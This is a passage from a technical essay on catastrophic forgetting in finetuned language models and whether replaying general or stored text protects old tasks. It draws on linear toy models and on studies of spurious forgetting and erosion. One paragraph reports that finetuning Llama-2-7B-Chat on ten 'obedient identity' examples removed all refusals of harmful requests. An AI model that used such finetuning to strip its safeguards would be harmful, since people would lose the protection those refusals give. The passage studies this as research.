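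Once the model has learned a task thoroughly, g_old is close to zero, so the gradient condition predicts that the next step will do almost no harm. But the condition's derivation leaves out the higher-order terms, which matter most at that point, even though Chen and colleagues trained on their facts until the loss was near zero. The largest of these terms depends on curvature, meaning how steeply the old loss rises as the weights move away in a given direction. The loss may rise steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, in which case replay helps if it steers the weights away from the steep directions.

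### A model with three weights

A linear model with three weights shows this without approximation. Its output is the sum of each weight times the matching number in the input. The new task has the input (0.6, 0, 0.8), and training must raise the output on it by 1 with the smallest change to the weights. Replay uses two texts, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and keeps the outputs on both unchanged.

Without replay, the smallest change adds (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the weights, which raises the output by 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. With replay, the first two weights can't move, so the third must rise by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. The table shows how far each solution shifts the output on three possible old tasks. Any shift counts as forgetting.

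| Input of the old task | Shift without replay | Shift with replay |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Replay fully protects the old task at (1, 0, 0), although the model never sees that task's correct answer again. But it increases forgetting on the task at (0, 0.6, 0.8), which depends mostly on the third weight. Replay keeps the first weight from changing, so the model has to fit the new task by changing the third weight alone. General replay can therefore worsen forgetting on tasks that the replayed text does not cover.

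Replay also increases the length of the total weight change from 1 to 1.25. For an old task whose input has length 1 and points in a random direction, the average squared shift rises from 0.33 to 0.52. So in this model, replaying text would harm old tasks on average if they had nothing in common with it. The argument for replaying general text depends on real tasks using many of the same features as ordinary prose.

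The more the text covers the new task, the harder that task is to learn. If the new input were (0.8, 0, 0.6), the third weight would have to rise by 1.67. If the input lay entirely on the first two axes, the model couldn't learn the task at all. Real replay only penalises changes, so it would slow learning rather than prevent it. This might explain why a heavy TM loss did so badly with LoRA in the fifteen-task test, since the model had few directions left for new learning.

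The example assumes that replay preserves the model's outputs from just before the new task. If replay instead preserves the base model's outputs, the same text can undo the old task. Suppose the base model's weights are all zero and the old task raised the output at (1, 0, 0) to 1. Replay would then pull that output back to 0, erasing the old task completely, whereas training without replay would move it to 1.6. Web pages overlap with a finetuned task much less than the text in this example does, so the pull on a real model should be weaker.

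Linear models can suggest why forgetting happens, but they don't show how much to expect. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022), Evron, Moroshko and colleagues showed that training a linear model fully on each new task moves it to the nearest solution for that task, as in the example. They found that forgetting ranged from none in some cases to the maximum possible in others. Their results extend to deep networks only when the network is almost linear in its weights.

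### Evidence that direction matters

LoRA did well in the fifteen-task test without any text, so restraining the weights may be enough to protect old tasks. But *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) provides evidence that the restraint must apply to the right directions. Its method stores a set of directions to protect, but no old examples. After four tasks, the researchers rotated the stored directions and then trained the network on a fifth. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed, even though the protection was as strong as before.

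The protection was also fairly task-specific. When the researchers blocked the consolidation phase for only the fourth task, accuracy on that task ended at 38.7% instead of 70.7%, while accuracy on the three older tasks fell by 2.5 points. LoRA's good result shows that a broad limit on changes can sometimes be enough, but a method that allows larger changes has to protect the right directions.

In practice, replay that covers too little can also be worse than no replay. In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026), a linear classifier learned 1,000 image classes in sequence, using features from DINOv2, an existing image model. With examples from all earlier tasks, it retained 83.7% of the oldest classes. With examples from only the last five tasks, it retained 41.2%, less than with no replay. Three stored examples per class were enough to retain 78.8%, so coverage mattered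 more than the number of examples.

The classes in a classifier compete, so each replayed example of a recent class lowers the scores of old classes missing from the replayed data. This differs somewhat from the mechanism in the three-weight model. Web pages contain no rival labels for a restaurant review, so they should do less harm of this kind. These figures also come from single runs.

Shared directions can explain several cases where general text failed to protect a task. Web pages did not preserve "neutral" as an answer to inference questions, and nothing in those pages depends on that label. Random words made forgetting worse when mixed into later fact training, which may have happened because the damage moved elsewhere.

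It is harder to explain how general text protected newly learned trivia in models that had lost their general capabilities. The text may have protected something narrower, such as the model's ability to retrieve the answers it had learned.

### Lost access and lost knowledge

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, treat performance on a task as the sum of the model's underlying knowledge and its task alignment, meaning its ability to apply that knowledge to the task. Spurious forgetting is a loss of task alignment while the knowledge remains.

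To separate the two, they trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, then finetuned it to answer questions about those people, such as when someone was born. Next, they finetuned it on the same kind of questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of the 62,500 training steps on this task, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, and it later rose only to about 20%.

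To test whether the knowledge was gone, they trained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Training on one half can't teach the facts in the other, so any recovery must come from knowledge the model still had. Recovered accuracy was close to 100% after the first 150 steps and still 96% at the end of the second task. So only about 4 points of the roughly 80-point drop in accuracy came from lost knowledge.

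A model can regain access to an earlier task from far fewer examples than half of the old data. The same researchers finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity. The model had refused every harmful request in their safety test before this finetuning, and it refused none afterward. They restored its safety score to about 99% with ten harmful requests and matching refusals, none from the original safety data.

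The early collapse in the biography experiment fits the gradient condition. Zheng and colleagues found that the gradients of the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions at the start of training on the new one. They averaged the direction of the early damage over ten runs and prevented the weights from moving that way, but this raised final accuracy on the old task only from 11.2% to 13.3% at best. The direction varied too much between runs for this to work, with an average cosine similarity of 0.4 (identical directions would score 1).

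Freezing the embeddings and bottom layers raised the final accuracy to 44.2%, and replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 76.9%. Even with replay, the model's alignment with the old task collapsed in the first steps, then recovered while the model learned the new one. Replay may work better than a fixed constraint here because its gradient changes as the damage appears.

Palit and colleagues explain how so much could disappear from view so quickly. In their simplest model, each fact links a key, which stands for the subject, to an answer. All keys share a common component of strength α, much as questions about hometowns share most of their wording. When the model learns new facts, the hidden state for each old fact moves by approximately

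−α × (average error on the new facts).

If all the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, the errors push in the same direction, and every old hidden state moves the same way. This shared push enters every state with weight α, while a new fact's own error enters its own state with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the shared push had 64 times the weight. The model therefore learns which group of answers to favour long before it learns which answer belongs to which subject.

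The model can't read out the old facts at this stage, but they are recoverable because their hidden states have shifted together and are still distinct from one another. Their recovery depends on normalization, a standard step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Without it, the collapse was permanent. If the part that identifies a fact has length 1 and the shared shift has length 3 at a right angle to it, rescaling the total to length 1 shrinks the identifying part to 0.32. This shrinking does little harm to the new facts at first, because the model doesn't know them yet. Once it does, the shift obscures them too, so training reverses the shift and the old facts become readable again.

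At the same time, each old hidden state drifts more slowly towards the answers of new facts whose keys resemble its own. These drifts differ from fact to fact and accumulate without reversing. Palit and colleagues call this lasting part of forgetting "erosion".

Recovery is less reliable in a real language model. OLMo 2 1B recovered its old facts after learning about invented people whose employers and home cities were random, but not after learning about real products. The researchers think this is because the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update still brought most of the facts back, whereas removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing.

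### What could general text repair?

Neither of these studies replayed general text, so we can only infer how it would affect the two kinds of damage. It could plausibly reverse a shared shift, because its varied next words push the model away from a narrow set of answers. This would help every old task that suffered from the same shift, even if the text contained no information about those tasks.

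Fact-specific erosion is different because a web page contains information about a particular old fact only by chance, so it can't restore that fact once later training has overwritten it. Replaying general text might slow the erosion by limiting how much the model changes overall, or it might move the erosion elsewhere, as in the three-weight example. In that example's terms, the shared shift is movement along an axis that general text probably covers, while fact-specific erosion is mostly movement along axes that it doesn't.

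The fifteen-task sequence seems to meet the conditions for a shared shift, because each task's prompts repeat the same instruction and its answers come from a handful of labels. The collapse in accuracy on inference tasks after training on COPA also looks like the model losing access to the skill.

This could also explain why hidden-state matching worked so much better than next-token loss on the same thousand pages. Palit and colleagues observed the shift in the hidden states just before the model turns them into predictions. General Sample Replay constrains the hidden states at that point and so would act on the shift directly.

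The weak result for KL loss is a problem for this explanation. A shift that changes the model's predictions on web pages should raise the KL loss, yet adding that loss to plain replay barely reduced forgetting. Perhaps the shift hardly affects predictions on a web page, where the surrounding words largely determine the next one, but still changes the hidden states. A researcher could check this by comparing the average hidden state before and after each new task, on both the web pages and old-task prompts. If both averages moved in the same direction, that would strongly support the explanation.

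Some evidence suggests that unrelated training can restore lost abilities. Zheng and colleagues finetuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes coding and mathematics. Accuracy on some earlier tasks dropped sharply, occasionally to zero, and then rebounded as the model trained on other tasks. Palit and colleagues cite work from the 1980s and 1990s in which small networks recovered forgotten associations after learning unrelated ones. But the TRACE tasks all pair an instruction with an answer, a format web pages lack, so web text may restore lost abilities less well than another finetuning task would.

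### Better learning without less forgetting

Kotha and Liang found that replay improved performance on new tasks, which can raise AP even if replay doesn't protect old ones. They trained each 150-million-parameter model on 4 billion tokens in total, including 4 million distinct tokens from the target domain. They shortened pretraining to offset the replay added during finetuning, so the models with replay got no extra computation. They also tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the target data for the runs without replay. Even so, for instruction following, training with replay on 4 million target tokens worked as well as training without it on about 7.5 million, a 1.87-fold gain.

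Replay may steady the start of finetuning partly by giving the model more steps to recover from an early jump in loss. Kotha and Liang also suggest overfitting as a cause, and illustrate it with a linear model with 400 weights. Finetuning has to adjust the pretrained weights slightly, using a small number of noisy examples. With fewer examples than weights, the model fits the noise and does worse than guessing. Adding pretraining examples reduces this error.

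In that linear model, a well-chosen penalty on the size of the weights reduced the error much more than replay did. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, is the obvious counterpart in language models, but it helped the new task less than the best share of replay did. So replay may be a convenient substitute for a better form of regularization that nobody has found yet.

Better learning explains almost none of the gain in the fifteen-task test, perhaps because the tasks were already familiar. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the target data into pretraining, replay during the final stage no longer helped with code and helped much less with the other two domains. Llama had probably been trained on many reviews and encyclopedia entries before Zhang and colleagues finetuned it. Replay did improve learning of Basque, which is much rarer in Llama's training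 data, in a test that used the same model and source of web text as General Sample Replay. AP is therefore most likely to overstate protection when the tasks in a sequence are rare and have little data.

Replay text that is more similar to the new task doesn't always help the model learn it better. On web navigation, ordinary instruction-following conversations helped more than demonstrations from another web navigation dataset. The best replay text for learning a new task may therefore differ from the best text for protecting an old one.

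### What protection depends on

The base model's existing ability at the old task matters most when the base model is also the reference. General text does much less to protect anything the model learned only in finetuning, such as the company's own grading scale. Tasks that were rare in pretraining therefore stand to gain the most from general replay while the model learns them, but it probably protects them the least afterwards. A developer can estimate the base model's ability at a task by giving it a few examples in the prompt and measuring its accuracy before any finetuning.

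The text also has to be similar enough to the old task that the same damage affects both. *Replay on Demand* (2026) adds replay when the model's loss on the replay text rises above the base model's, so it can only react to forgetting that shows up in that text. This loss tracked the model's actual abilities least closely when the replay data was a substitute, though the method still led to far less forgetting than training without replay. A steady loss on web pages is therefore poor evidence that a model can still grade reviews. Even stored samples can cover too little, as with the robot that kept following the new instruction even though its training included replayed frames from the old task.

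Replay can fail even when it covers the earlier task well. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a network can forget a task while replaying all of its data. This happens when the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs the signal in the old one. Learning the tasks with the strongest signal first can help prevent it.

How much replay can still achieve depends on whether the model has lost the knowledge itself or only access to it. Zheng and colleagues' recovery test also works on a small scale. A company that has deleted its reviews could write a few dozen new ones, briefly train a copy of the model on some of them and test it on the rest. If accuracy returns to its old level, the knowledge was still there and general text had a chance of protecting it. If accuracy stays low, the company will probably have to teach the task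 again.

How far the weights move affects both kinds of damage. Palit and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made the early collapse deeper, but the low point came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts. Some of the extra forgetting at high learning rates is therefore temporary. Erosion keeps growing as long as training continues, so training long after the model has learned the new task permanently removes more of the old knowledge. Stopping during the collapse, however, leaves that knowledge hidden. The best time to stop for the old task may be soon after the model has learned the new one, at least where the shared shift reverses by itself.
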